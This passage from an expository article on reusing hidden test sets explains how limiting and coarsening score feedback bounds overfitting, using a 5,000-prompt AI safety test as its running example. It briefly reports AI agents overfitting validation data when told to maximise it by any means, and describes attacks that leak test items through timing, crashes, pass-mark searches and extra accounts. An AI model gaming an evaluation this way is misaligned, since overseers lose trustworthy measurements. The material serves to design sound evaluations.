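For plain pass-or-fail replies, this route is slightly worse than counting. With 50 bits on the 5,000-prompt test, the general result gives a margin of 6.5 points instead of 6.2. But the measure also covers replies with random noise, including those that satisfy differential privacy, a standard limit on how much any single item can affect the output. Approximate max-information adds up across adaptive rounds and does not grow under further processing, so an operator can give exact replies in some rounds and noisy ones in others and keep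 one running total. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) lists the same two properties as requirements for any measure used in adaptive data analysis.

One can also average the factor over the replies, as in the example where it came to 2. Smith calls the logarithm of this average the expected log-distortion and shows that it never exceeds the description length. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) uses the same quantity under the name maximal leakage, and again the probability of a bad event grows by at most the averaged factor. If the test set determines the replies, the average equals the number of possible transcripts. Counting transcripts then gives the same bound, so an operator gains from the more refined theory only by adding randomness.

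The factor $2^k$ also corrects significance tests. An operator might declare a new model safer than the old one if a test gives a p-value below 0.05. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) corrects that threshold for $k$ bits of max-information by subtracting any probability set aside and then dividing by $2^k$. The counting theorem justifies the same division for counted replies, so after ten pass-or-fail replies the p-value would have to be below about 0.00005.

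### Why average information is a weaker guarantee

Information theory has an older and more familiar measure of dependence, Shannon's mutual information. It averages the logarithm of the factor instead of taking the logarithm of the average, and this gives rare, highly revealing replies much less weight. Russo and Zou proved that it limits the average inflation of a selected result. For scores between 0 and 1, with the mutual information $I$ measured in natural units (one bit is 0.693 of them), their bound becomes

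$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\hat{s} - s]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2n}}.$$

*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) extended the result to infinitely many possible models. Xu and Raginsky count everything the choice of model reveals about the dataset, whereas Russo and Zou count only what it reveals about the candidates' scores. Russo and Zou's quantity is never larger, but it is often harder to calculate.

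Predictable replies carry few bits. A pass-or-fail reply that the submitter could have guessed with 99% confidence carries 0.08 bits on average. Fifty of them carry 4 bits, which limits the average inflation to 1.7 points, compared with 5.9 points for fifty replies that are each as likely to be "pass" as "fail". Russo and Zou illustrate the effect with a simulation of 1,000 candidates, one of which is truly better than the rest. As its advantage increases, the analyst picks it more reliably, and both the mutual information and the inflation fall.

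But a small average inflation can include rare, very large errors. Suppose a test has 5,000 two-answer items, and a fault in its scoring software prints the whole answer key on a random 1 run in 100 and nothing on the others. The key contains up to 5,000 bits, so the mutual information is at most 50 bits, no more than fifty pass-or-fail replies could carry. A submitter who would otherwise guess gains only half a percentage point on average, but on the faulty runs scores 100% with a true score of 50%. With fifty pass-or-fail replies, a gap of 6.5 points or more between the measured and true scores occurs on at most 1 run in 1,000.

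The high-confidence bounds reflect this. In the counting formula, the bits and the term for confidence are added together. In Xu and Raginsky's formula for the number of test items needed, the information is divided by the acceptable risk, so a 5% risk multiplies it by 20. Smith quotes a bound that works out tighter for the 5,000-prompt test, and the difference from counting is still large:

| Guarantee for 50 bits | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
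|---|---|---|
| Number of possible transcripts is at most $2^{50}$ | 6.2 points | 6.3 points |
| Mutual information is at most 50 bits | 26.6 points | 59.5 points |

A better proof could not close this gap, because the faulty software does produce a 50-point error on 1% of runs. According to *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), when mutual information is limited, an event with very low probability on fresh data has "somewhat low probability" on reused data.

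Russo and Zou, in turn, fairly criticize max-information as a description of what a typical analyst does to a dataset. In their example with one superior candidate, it moves the wrong way, rising as that candidate's advantage grows and overfitting falls. With 1,000 candidates and no real difference between them, mutual information and max-information both equal 10 bits. If the best candidate wins 999 times in 1,000, mutual information drops to 0.02 bits, but max-information rises to 20 bits because each of the other candidates is so unlikely to be picked.

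An operator who has to approve a particular model needs to guard against a bad run, so the transcript count is the better basis for the error margin. It is also much easier to obtain, because the operator can work it out from the reply rule, whereas mutual information depends on how probable each reply was, and therefore on the submitter's plan and the unknown population. Mutual information is better suited to a researcher who wants to know how much inflation to expect on average across many contests.

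### When the count is valid

The operator has to settle the set of possible transcripts before the test begins. Suppose an operator allows 50 replies, and a team whose model has narrowly failed asks for ten more. If the operator agrees because the result was so close, that decision depends on the test prompts. The correct count is then at least 60 bits from the start, and it could be higher depending on what else the operator would have agreed to.

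The count also accumulates over the life of the test set. Publishing a full score when the test ends adds 12.3 bits for anyone who later submits a model built with knowledge of that score. Replies to other teams also count once a submitter can read them.

The other condition is that the submitter learns about the test items only through the counted replies. Any other route is a side channel, and some side channels are small enough to count. For example, a submission that crashes on certain prompts produces a third reply, "error", alongside "pass" and "fail". Fifty three-way replies come to 79 bits, which raises the margin from 6.2 points to 7.7. An error message that quotes the prompt that caused the crash reveals far more, and the operator would do better to suppress it than to count it.

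Timing can reveal more than the reply itself. Suppose scoring takes up to an hour and the submitter can see to the second when the reply arrives. A submitter could build a model that pauses on prompts about weapons, and the delay would show how many such prompts the test contains. With 3,600 possible arrival times, the timing of each reply carries up to 11.8 bits on top of the single bit the operator meant to send. Sending every reply at the same time of day removes the problem.

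Bertran and colleagues enforced the condition in software instead of just instructing their agents to follow it. They kept the validation examples, which served as the hidden test set, out of the agents' workspace. The agents could reach them only through an evaluation program that returned either a score or a single bit. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data.

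Test items in a model's pretraining data are the hardest case. A language model trained on the hidden prompts, or on accounts of what worked on them, depends on the test set before the first submission. The model at the root of the tree would have been different if the operator had drawn different prompts, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply even to a single submission with no feedback. The same is true of an AI agent that builds models for others, because its pretraining shapes every branch of its plan. Limiting the replies can't fix this, so the operator has to write or collect the prompts after the model's training data cutoff, or find some other way to show that the model wasn't trained on them.

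## Choosing how fine each reply is: rounded scores, grades and pass-or-fail

An operator who has closed the side channels can reveal fewer bits by making each reply coarser. A reply with $v$ possible values can reveal up to $\log_2 v$ bits. The table applies the margin formula to 50 replies on the 5,000-prompt test, at 95% confidence.

| Reply | Possible values | Bits per reply | Error margin after 50 replies (percentage points) | Replies that fit into 50 bits |
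|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 5,001 | 12.3 | 20.7 | 4 |
| Nearest tenth of a percent | 1,001 | 10.0 | 18.7 | 5 |
| Nearest whole percent | 101 | 6.7 | 15.3 | 7 |
| Five grades | 5 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 21 |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 | 6.2 | 50 |

The last column shows the trade-off between how detailed the replies are and how many an operator can send. To hold the margin at 6.2 points, the operator can send either 50 pass-or-fail replies or four exact scores.

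### Why rounding alone buys little

Rounding to the nearest whole percent merges about 50 neighbouring scores into one reply, but it removes less than half the bits and only a quarter of the margin. The number of bits depends on the logarithm of the grid width, so making the grid ten times coarser removes about 3.3 bits per reply, whether the operator goes from tenths of a point to whole points or from whole points to tens. The margin depends on the square root of the bits. To halve the 20.7-point margin, the operator has to cut the bits to a quarter, which means reducing 5,001 possible replies to eight.

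Fine rounding may not reduce feedback at all. Accuracy on 5,000 items moves in steps of 0.0002, so Kaggle's rounding to 0.00001 would leave all 5,001 possible scores distinct. Such rounding does limit feedback from metrics such as log-loss, which can take far more values.

Rounding is one of the limits that Blum and Hardt called poorly understood, and their results gave little reason to expect it to work. When they repeated their majority-vote simulation with scores rounded to steps of 1.58 percentage points, the public score still diverged from the score on untouched labels.

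A small change to the majority vote shows how little a whole-percent grid takes away. The submitter again sends coin-flip answers, but now weights each submission's vote by how far its reported score lies from 50%. After $k$ replies on $n$ items, the expected measured score is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{qk/n}\right),$$

where $q$ is the share of the variation in the scores that remains visible in the replies. Exact scores have $q = 1$. Whole percents keep 85% of the variation, and pass-or-fail replies with the mark at 50% keep 64%. After 50 replies on 5,000 items, the submitter reaches 54.0% with exact scores, 53.7% with whole percents and 53.2% with pass-or-fail.

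Coarser replies therefore improve the guarantee much more than they weaken this attack. Most of the 5,001 possible scores are so far from 50% that a coin-flip submission will never receive them, but the count behind the guarantee includes them all. The attack depends more on where the boundaries between replies fall than on how many there are. Five grades with boundaries at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% would reveal nothing to this submitter, because every coin-flip submission would receive the middle grade.

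A small test gives coarse scores even without rounding. The ARC Prize, a contest of abstract reasoning puzzles, scored entries on 100 hidden tasks, so each score had only 101 possible values. In its review of the year, ARC Prize (2024) still acknowledged some risk of overfitting, because the tasks had not changed since 2019 and had been used to score about 10,000 submissions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the case as an example of a slow information leak.

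Coarser replies could not have restored a guarantee there. Even pass-or-fail replies would have totalled 10,000 bits, and with 100 tasks the formula then gives a margin far above 100 points. The organisers have since separated the data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one set of 120 unpublished tasks for the running leaderboard and another 120 for the final scoring.

### Rounding error against leakage

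A reader who sees only the rounded reply faces two errors. The exact measured score may differ from the true score by up to the margin, and rounding can add up to half a grid step. If the grid has steps of width $g$, with scores running from 0 to 1, the total after $k$ replies is at most

$$\frac{g}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{k\ln(1/g + 1) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The first term grows with $g$ and the second shrinks. For 50 replies on 5,000 prompts, in percentage points:

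| Grid step | Largest rounding error | Error margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact score) | 0 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 15.3 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 14.2 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.9 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 11.1 | 16.1 |

Increasing the step $g$ by a small amount adds half that amount to the rounding error and reduces the margin $\varepsilon$ by $k/(4ng\varepsilon)$ times that amount. The total of the two is smallest when these changes are equal, which happens when $g$ is about $k/(2n\varepsilon)$, or 3.8 points here. The exact choice matters little, since any step between 2 and 5 points gives a total within 0.3 points of the best. With only ten replies, the best step falls to about 1.5 points and the total to 7.5.

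Helm's seminar slides use a step of $\sqrt{k/n}$ for the same trade-off, which would be 10 points on this test. Helm uses that step to prove how the error grows with $k$ and $n$, and a test's operator can do slightly better by trying a few step sizes in the formula.

The operator can avoid the trade-off by keeping the exact score and using it for the final decision. DrivenData, which hosts data science competitions, does this. In the forum thread *Leaderboard score precision*, a competitor, binga, asked for five or six decimals instead of four because the leading scores were so close. The organiser advised against putting weight on differences below 0.0001, and added that DrivenData kept more precise scores internally for close calls. Rounding then affects only the feedback the submitter sees, and how much that matters depends on how meaningful the missing digits were.

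### Digits finer than the noise

If a model handles about half the prompts safely, its score on 5,000 prompts has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so another sample of prompts would have given different digits after the decimal point. If two unrelated models both score near 50%, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, so a lead of 0.3 points is almost no evidence of which is better.

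The top two entries in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, were even closer than that. The contest judged entries by their root mean squared error to four decimals. The top two had errors of 0.856704 and 0.856714 on the final test (Feuerverger, 2012). Both round to 0.8567, so the prize went to the team that had submitted 20 minutes earlier. The test set held about 1.4 million ratings. If the prediction errors were roughly normal, chance alone would move either score by about 0.0005, fifty times the gap.

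Blum and Hardt checked how many of the top places in a Kaggle contest reflected real differences between submissions. They compared the first-place submission on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine, using 8,400 items that were not used for that ranking. After correcting for the nine comparisons, they found that only the eighth- and ninth-place submissions differed significantly from the leader.

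Successive versions of one model are a harder case because they succeed and fail on mostly the same prompts. Suppose that, out of 5,000 prompts, a new version succeeds on 65 that the old one failed and fails on 35 that the old one got right. The score rises by 30 prompts, or 0.6 points. If the change to the model had no real effect, those 100 prompts would split about evenly, with gains and losses typically differing by about 10. The improvement is three times that, so it is probably real, but a score rounded to the nearest whole percent may not show it.

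An exact score would show the 0.6-point difference, but the submitter could not tell whether the difference was real without knowing how many outcomes had changed. The operator knows that number and can run this kind of paired test privately. Blum and Hardt chose a paired test for their own comparison because competing submissions tend to make the same mistakes.

The number of meaningful digits in a score also depends on how good the models are. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) advises organisers to reserve at least $100/E$ test items, where $E$ is the error rate they expect from the best entry. With that many items, the standard deviation of the measured error rate is about a tenth of the error rate itself. If the best model fails on 7% of prompts, the test set needs about 1,430 prompts, so 5,000 is ample, but it needs 10,000 if the best model fails on only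 1%.

Evenly spaced scores can hide large relative differences near the top of the scale. Failure rates of 0.6% and 1.4% both round to a score of 99%, although one model fails more than twice as often as the other. An operator with five grades could instead space the boundaries more closely near the top, at 90%, 95%, 98% and 99.5%. Each reply would still reveal at most 2.3 bits, because that limit depends on the number of grades and not on where the boundaries are.

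### What happens at a boundary

Zheng points out that when scores are rounded to the nearest 0.01, nobody can distinguish 0.644 from 0.636, since both appear as 0.64. But 0.646 appears as 0.65, so it looks 0.01 better than 0.644 when the real difference is 0.002. Rounding therefore hides small differences between scores that round to the same value and can magnify them between scores that don't.

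When the operator reported exact scores, the team with 40 useless tweaks turned lucky shifts of about 10 prompts each into a false gain of 3.2 points. If the operator reports whole percents instead, the result depends on the original model's score. At 50.0%, a tweak has to gain or lose about 25 prompts to change the reply, and on average fewer than one of the 40 does, so the team learns almost nothing. At 50.5%, which the operator rounds up to 51%, every tweak that loses prompts changes the reply to 50%. The team can then separate the lucky tweaks from the unlucky ones and get the full false gain of 3.2 points again.

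A submitter who controls individual answers can deliberately move their score to a point where the reply changes. An example is a test with two possible answers per item and a pass mark above 50%, where the operator replies only "pass" or "fail".

1. The submitter starts from a set of answers that passes. Reversing all 5,000 answers gives a set that fails.
2. Reversing them one at a time creates a chain of sets between those two. The submitter tests the set in the middle, keeps the half of the chain whose ends have different replies, and repeats.
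3. After 13 queries, two sets remain that differ in a single answer, one passing and one failing. The passing set has exactly as many right answers as it needs.
4. The submitter reverses one other answer in the passing set. The reply changes to "fail" if that answer was right and stays at "pass" if it was wrong.

After that, each query reveals one label with certainty, as an exact score would. Keeping the pass mark secret doesn't help, because the search never uses its value. The same search works when scores are rounded to whole percents, starting from any two submissions that get different replies.

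The damage is slight when few queries are allowed. With 50 queries, the submitter uses 13 on the search and learns 37 labels. If the pass mark is 90%, about four of those 37 answers were wrong, and correcting them adds less than 0.1 points. The search matters for a test that allows thousands of queries, where an operator might assume that one-word replies reveal nothing.

### When pass-or-fail carries less than a bit

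A pass-or-fail reply gives the submitter almost no information when the model's score is far from the pass mark. A model with a true score of 93% has a measured score with a standard deviation of 0.36 points. If the pass mark is also 93%, the model passes about half the time and the reply carries one bit of information about the test prompts. With the mark at 93.5%, the model passes on about 8% of draws of the test prompts, and the reply carries 0.4 bits on average. At 94%, it passes on 3 draws in 1,000 and the average is 0.03 bits. At 95%, the average is practically zero.

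Counting replies at these averages could make the margin too small, because the operator cannot know in advance how far from the pass mark the submissions will fall. Fifty replies at 0.03 bits come to 1.5 bits, for which the margin formula would give 2.2 points instead of 6.2. But a team working to pass the test will move towards the mark, so its replies become most informative just before the operator has to decide whether to approve the model. A submitter can also make a good model slightly worse until it sits on the mark, as in the search above.

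The average also gives little weight to rare surprises. If a model with a true score of 93% passes at 94%, the prompts happened to suit it, and the margin is meant to cover this error. The worst-case count therefore includes a full bit for every reply.

If testing stops at the first pass, fifty submissions can reveal at most 5.7 bits about the test set instead of 50, and the margin for the model that passes is 2.8 points.

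### What the submitter loses

Suppose a test has a pass mark of 90%, and a team submits four versions of a model that score 86.1%, 89.4%, 87.0% and 91.2%. The replies are fail, fail, fail and pass. The team doesn't learn that the second version was a large improvement, that the third undid most of it, or that the second was a better starting point than the third. Once a version has passed, later ones can improve or get worse without changing the reply, as long as they don't fall below 90%. Replying with one of five grades would show the team some of these changes, but only when a score crosses one of the four boundaries between grades.

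This loss affects honest developers as much as anyone. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) draw on their experience with the DREAM challenges, a series of biomedical prediction contests. Organisers of such contests often round scores and cap submissions because the data, such as those from a clinical trial, may be impossible to collect again. Chaibub Neto and colleagues call the practice "far from ideal" because it also limits how far participants can refine their models, and refining them is the purpose of the contest.

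A capable team can still make a lot of progress with coarse replies. In the Causality Challenge, the test sets might follow a different distribution from the training set, and the organisers wanted to keep the test distributions hidden. During the contest, the submission page showed entrants only which quarter of all submissions an entry fell into, except on two toy problems, where it gave exact scores. Chang and Lin (2008), in *Feature Ranking Using Linear SVM*, describe making 60 entries under this rule. At two bits per quartile, that comes to 120 bits if each entry received one reply.

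They used the quartiles to settle some large questions. One of the four datasets contained artificial noise, and their entries reached the top quarter only after they filtered it out. They also compared several ways of ranking the input features by importance, and one of these reached the top quarter on all four datasets. For finer comparisons they used their own training data, holding back a fifth at a time to test on. When the organisers released the exact scores afterwards, the chosen method was the best of the candidates on three of the four datasets. Their final entries ranked first on two tasks, second on one and third on the other.

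Chang and Lin had between 500 and 16,033 labelled training examples for each of these tasks. A submitter with good practice data can make most decisions privately, without learning anything about the hidden test, and submit only when the practice data cannot settle a decision. A submitter with little practice data depends on the replies for direction, and a fixed pass mark gives none until a version crosses it. A reply that compares each submission with the best one so far would give some of that direction while still revealing only one bit.

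## Reporting a score only when it beats the previous best

The Ladder is a reporting rule that compares each submission with the best one so far and releases a new score only when the submission wins by a clear margin. Blum and Hardt proposed it for machine learning competitions. The operator fixes a step size $\eta$ before the test begins and then follows the same routine for every submission:

1. Score the submission on the hidden test set.
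2. If the result exceeds the last released score by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and release it.
3. Otherwise, repeat the last released score.

The first submission always gets a score. (The one-bit ladder of Bertran and colleagues keeps the comparison but leaves out the score.) Here is a run of six submissions with a step of 5 points:

| Submission | Measured score | Needed for a new release | Reply |
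|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3% | any score | 70% |
| 2 | 74.6% | above 75% | 70% |
| 3 | 76.8% | above 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 79.4% | above 80% | 75% |
| 5 | 73.0% | above 80% | 75% |
| 6 | 83.1% | above 80% | 85% |

The team learns that its third and sixth versions were clear improvements. It doesn't learn that the fourth scored 2.6 points higher than the third, or that the fifth was worse than the fourth. Rounding makes the last reported score 1.9 points too high, and the team will see a new score only if a later version scores above 90%.

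The Ladder also stops the team that could exploit plain rounding by making 40 useless tweaks to a model that scored 50.5%. With a 1-point step, the operator releases 51% for that model and repeats it until a submission scores above 52%. Each tweak shifts the score by about 0.2 points, so all 40 get the same reply. The search for a pass mark also fails, because it needs a reply that can go up and down many times at the same boundary, and the Ladder's reply never goes down.

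### Only the best score has to be right

The Ladder doesn't estimate the true score of every submission. It only tracks the best true score so far, and Blum and Hardt defined a measure of accuracy to match. If $R_t$ is the reply to submission $f_t$, the leaderboard error after $k$ submissions is

$$\max_{1 \le t \le k}\Big|\max_{1 \le i \le t} s(f_i) - R_t\Big|,$$

the largest gap that ever opens between the reply and the true score of the best model submitted up to that point. In the run above, the reply to the fifth submission is an estimate for the best of the first five models, and says nothing precise about the fifth.

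Hardt and Recht call this relaxation the leaderboard principle. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient rule can accurately score many more than $n^2$ adaptive submissions to a test set of $n$ items. That limit applies to rules that must score every submission accurately, so it does not rule out a small leaderboard error.

A contest with many teams needs to track more than one best score. The operator can run a separate Ladder for each team, which works if no team has a second account. Blum and Hardt's more cautious alternative is to run a Ladder for each rank. The operator compares a new submission with the one holding each place in turn, starting from the top, regardless of which account sent it.

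### Counting the transcripts

The last released score is a multiple of $\eta$, so a result that beats it by more than $\eta$ rounds to a value at least one step higher. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the Ladder can release at most $1/\eta + 1$ scores, including the first, however long the test goes on. With $\eta = 0.05$, the limit is 21 scores.

To describe a transcript of $t$ replies, it is enough to list the releases, because every other reply repeats the one before it. Each entry in the list needs the number of the submission, which takes at most $\log_2(2t)$ bits, and the released value, which takes at most $\log_2(2/\eta)$ bits. Together they come to $\log_2(4t/\eta)$. Another $\log_2(2t)$ bits record how far the test has got, so that the count covers every submission along the way. The total is

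$$\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}+1\Big)\log_2\frac{4t}{\eta} + \log_2(2t) \;\le\; \Big(\frac{1}{\eta}+2\Big)\log_2\frac{4t}{\eta}.$$

In Blum and Hardt's compression claim, the number of bits needed to record the replies grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions, whereas with pass-or-fail replies every submission adds a full bit.

The usual formula turns these bits into a margin $\varepsilon$ between measured and true scores. The reply can also differ from the best measured score by up to one step, so the leaderboard error is at most $\varepsilon + \eta$. A small step makes the reply more precise but allows more releases. Leaving out constants, the total for $k$ submissions is about

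$$\eta + \sqrt{\frac{\log(kn)}{\eta n}}.$$

The two parts are equal when $\eta^3 = \log(kn)/n$, which gives a leaderboard error of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$.

| Reporting rule | Order of the worst-case error | Test items needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Every score released | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | 4 times as many |
| Ladder | $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ | about 8 times as many |
| Limit for any rule | $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ | 4 times as many |

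On a test with 5,000 items, going from 1,000 submissions to 100,000 multiplies the first error by ten and the Ladder's by about 1.09.

Blum and Hardt proved the limit in the last row by hiding one slightly better model among $k$ otherwise equal models. If its advantage is much smaller than $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, some of the others will score just as high by chance, and no rule can identify the better model. This holds even when the submitter fixes all the models in advance.

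### The guarantee on 5,000 prompts

For 1,000 submissions to the 5,000-prompt test with a 5-point step, the claim gives $22 \times \log_2(80{,}000)$, or about 358 bits. The margin for that many bits is 15.9 points, and adding the step brings the total to 20.9. Releasing every exact score would give a margin of 92 points, which is no guarantee. However, a margin of about 21 points is still too wide for deciding whether to approve or reject a model.

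The theorem shows that the total grows slowly, from 19.2 points after 100 submissions to 25.1 after a million. Simpler rules do better when there are few submissions. A hundred pass-or-fail replies, for example, have a margin of 8.5 points. The Ladder does better when submissions reach the high hundreds or when their number isn't known in advance.

Part of the 21 points comes from a loose count. Zheng noticed that the list doesn't need the released values. If a release raises the score by three steps, the list can include that submission's number three times, and the released values can be worked out from the repeats. This reduces the count to $(1/\eta + 1)\log_2(2k)$.

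We can also count the transcripts exactly. With $m = 1/\eta$ steps, a transcript is a sequence that never decreases and whose entries each take one of $m+1$ values. Adding up the number of sequences that could precede each of the $k$ submissions gives $\binom{k+m}{m+1}$.

| Count for 1,000 submissions, 5-point step | Bits | Margin (points) | Largest rounding gap (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
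| Submission number and value of each release | 358 | 15.9 | 5 | 20.9 |
| Submission number for each step up | 230 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 15.3 |
| Exact count | 144 | 10.2 | 2.5 | 12.7 |

The lower two rows are also based on Zheng's simplified version of the rule, which keeps the reply within half a step of the best measured score. Changing the step hardly helps, because any step from 4 to 10 points gives a total of about 13.

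The Ladder needs a large test set to achieve high precision. Zheng estimates that an error of 0.01 takes about a million test items, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With those factors included, the number rises to nearly five million for 1,000 submissions. Few contests have that many items, and Zheng doubts that the Ladder would be worth using even in those that do, since competitors could make better use of the extra items as training data.

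### Versions that need less tuning

Blum and Hardt found it hard to choose one step that suits a whole contest, because improvements may shrink from several points each to a fraction of a point. Their parameter-free Ladder computes a new step for each submission. The operator takes the difference between the new model and the previous best on every test item, calculates the standard deviation $s$ of these differences, and releases a new score only if the improvement exceeds $s/\sqrt{n}$. This is roughly a one-sided paired significance test at the 0.15 level.

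The new version in the earlier example, which gains 65 prompts and loses 35, passes this test easily. With 100 changed outcomes out of 5,000, $s/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.2 points, or 10 prompts. The net improvement is 30 prompts, so the operator releases the new score. A Ladder with a fixed 5-point step would not have released it.

The method loses its guarantee without a fixed step, because the number of releases could exceed 21 or any other small limit. Blum and Hardt describe the test as primarily heuristic, because submissions that depend on earlier replies violate its assumptions and the operator applies it many times without correction.

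Zheng's simplified Ladder goes the other way and drops the comparison with a margin altogether. The operator shows the best measured score so far, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$:

$$R_t = \max\big(R_{t-1}, [\hat{s}(f_t)]_\eta\big),$$

where $[x]_\eta$ means $x$ rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Rounding already supplies a margin, because the reply cannot change until the score is at least half a step above it. In the run of six, the replies become 70, 75, 75, 80, 80 and 85, so the team gets one more sign of progress. The transcripts are still sequences that never decrease, and the bit count stays the same. An operator who can explain "best score so far, to the nearest 5%" has explained the whole rule.

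A minimum improvement can also serve purposes unrelated to hidden data. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents compete on open mathematical problems. To take first place, a submission must beat the current best by a threshold set separately for each problem. The organisers want the threshold low enough to encourage agents to keep refining solutions, but high enough that trivial edits or rounding differences between computers don't change the leader. Bianchi and colleagues publish the scoring programs, so agents can check any solution themselves and there is no hidden data for the threshold to protect. Tiny gains can be real on these problems. One record improved from 0.380876 to 0.380871, a difference too small to occur on a hidden test of 5,000 prompts.

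### Attacks on the Ladder

Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote attack against the parameter-free Ladder with 4,000 hidden labels. They adapted the attack so that the submitter combines only the submissions that set a new record, since the others reveal nothing useful. The resulting bias was no larger than what one would expect by chance from the best of $k$ random guesses, which is about 2.6 points for 1,000 submissions. Among 1,000 coin-flip submissions, only seven or eight on average beat everything before them, so the vote combines those few instead of about 500.

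Zheng broke the same version with a less random attack. The submitter starts with half the answers 1 and half 0, then swaps one 1 with one 0 in each new submission, which changes two answers. If both were wrong before, the score rises by $2/n$, while the margin $s/\sqrt{n}$ for two changed items is about $1.4/n$. The operator therefore releases a new score, and the submitter keeps the swap. Changing one answer at a time would not work, because the gain and the margin would both equal $1/n$ and the rule requires a strictly larger gain. The margin was supposed to screen out luck, but it shrinks to nearly zero when consecutive submissions are nearly identical.

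A fixed step stops this because a two-item gain is far too small to trigger a release. In Zheng's simulations, the Ladder withstood similar trial-and-error attacks with a 1-point step and 1,000 items, far fewer than the theorem requires.

Extra accounts are a more serious weakness. With $M$ accounts, the submitter can collect $M$ separate lists of releases, and Zheng's count becomes $(M/\eta + 1)\log_2(2k)$. Ten accounts raise the margin for 1,000 submissions from 12.8 points to 39. A submitter who opens a new account for every submission gets a score each time, so the Ladder no longer limits feedback.

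Chaibub Neto and colleagues found a further problem on small biomedical datasets. Their submitter wants to predict a number from many features, none of which has any real connection to it:

1. Submit a model for each feature alone, and keep the last feature that caused a new release.
2. Submit models that combine it with each remaining feature, and again keep the last one that caused a release.
3. Continue in this way, adding one feature per round.

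In a simulation with 120 cases and 1,000 features, the operator used about a third of the cases for the public score and applied the paired test at the 0.15 level. After ten rounds, which take nearly 10,000 submissions, the model had a mean squared error of around 0.4 on the public cases, but its expected error on fresh data was close to 1. In tests on real brain-scan measurements, a stricter level of 0.01 reduced the overfitting considerably.

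They responded with LadderBoot, which averages the score over a few random resamples of the test items so that the submitter can't easily see which feature caused a release. Using ten resamples hid the releases well, but using 1,000 did not. A submitter could still send the same model many times and average the replies, so they recommend combining the method with a cap on submissions or a check for duplicates. They think an organiser who now allows three submissions might then safely allow 30 or 300. They base this judgement on experiments and have no theorem for their setting.

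*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes the attack most relevant to the theory. The plain majority vote soon stops getting feedback because random guesses no longer beat the previous best. In Hardt's shifted version, the submitter knows some of the answers and deliberately gets them wrong at the start. Correcting a batch of them before each new set of coin flips raises every submission above the last released score, so each one gets a new score. Each new score uses up a full step of known answers, which limits the submitter to about $1/\eta$ scores. The vote then produces a false gain of order $\sqrt{1/(\eta n)}$, which also appears in the Ladder's upper bound, apart from the logarithm.

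Hardt uses this to prove that no "faithful" rule can have a leaderboard error much below $n^{-1/3}$. A rule is faithful if the new scores it releases usually lie within $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ of the measured scores. Hardt includes both of the 2015 Ladders in this class. Strictly, the fixed-step Ladder belongs there only if it rounds finely (to about 1.4 points or less on 5,000 items) or doesn't round at all, as in Hardt and Recht's textbook version.

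On a test of realistic size, such as 5,000 items, the attack achieves much less than the bound allows. With a 5-point step, it gets about 20 useful replies, which produce a false gain of at most about 2 points, compared with the bound's total of 12.7. An operator should still plan for the larger figure, since nobody has shown that the shifted vote is the best possible attack.

To reduce the leaderboard error below order $n^{-1/3}$, Hardt adds random noise to both the comparison and the released score. This method, the Shaky Ladder, has an error of order $n^{-0.4}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes 5.7 times as many items instead of eight. In simulation, noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$ removed most of the effect of the majority-vote attack. For 5,000 items that is 4.2 points, about as coarse as the rounding it would replace. Hardt conjectures that an error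 of order $n^{-0.5}$ is possible, but shows that any improvement on $n^{-0.4}$ would also improve the best known methods for the harder problem of scoring every submission accurately.

### Replaying a real Kaggle contest

Blum and Hardt also tested whether the parameter-free Ladder, besides resisting attacks, would be useful to honest competitors. They used submissions from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, whose test set had 12,000 items, 3,600 for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final one. They could process 1,785 of the 1,830 submissions from 200 teams, and they recomputed both leaderboards as if Kaggle had used the Ladder throughout.

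The rankings barely changed. In the top ten of the final leaderboard, the entries in sixth and eighth place swapped. On the public leaderboard, the entries in fifth to seventh place changed order. These differences were too small to be statistically significant.

The replay shows that the Ladder would have barely reduced the accuracy of the contest's rankings. It cannot show that the Ladder prevents overfitting, because the contest had hardly any overfitting. The leading 50 submissions scored slightly worse on the public part than on the final part, probably because the public part happened to contain more hard photographs. The replay also cannot show how teams would have worked with less feedback, since they chose these 1,785 submissions after seeing full scores. Blum and Hardt wondered whether requiring a significant improvement might lead to better submissions, and suggested a live contest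 to find out.

They also suggested that the Ladder could explain why so many contests show little overfitting. If researchers react only when a model clearly beats the previous best, they ignore most of the information in the scores and are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

### Several scores at once

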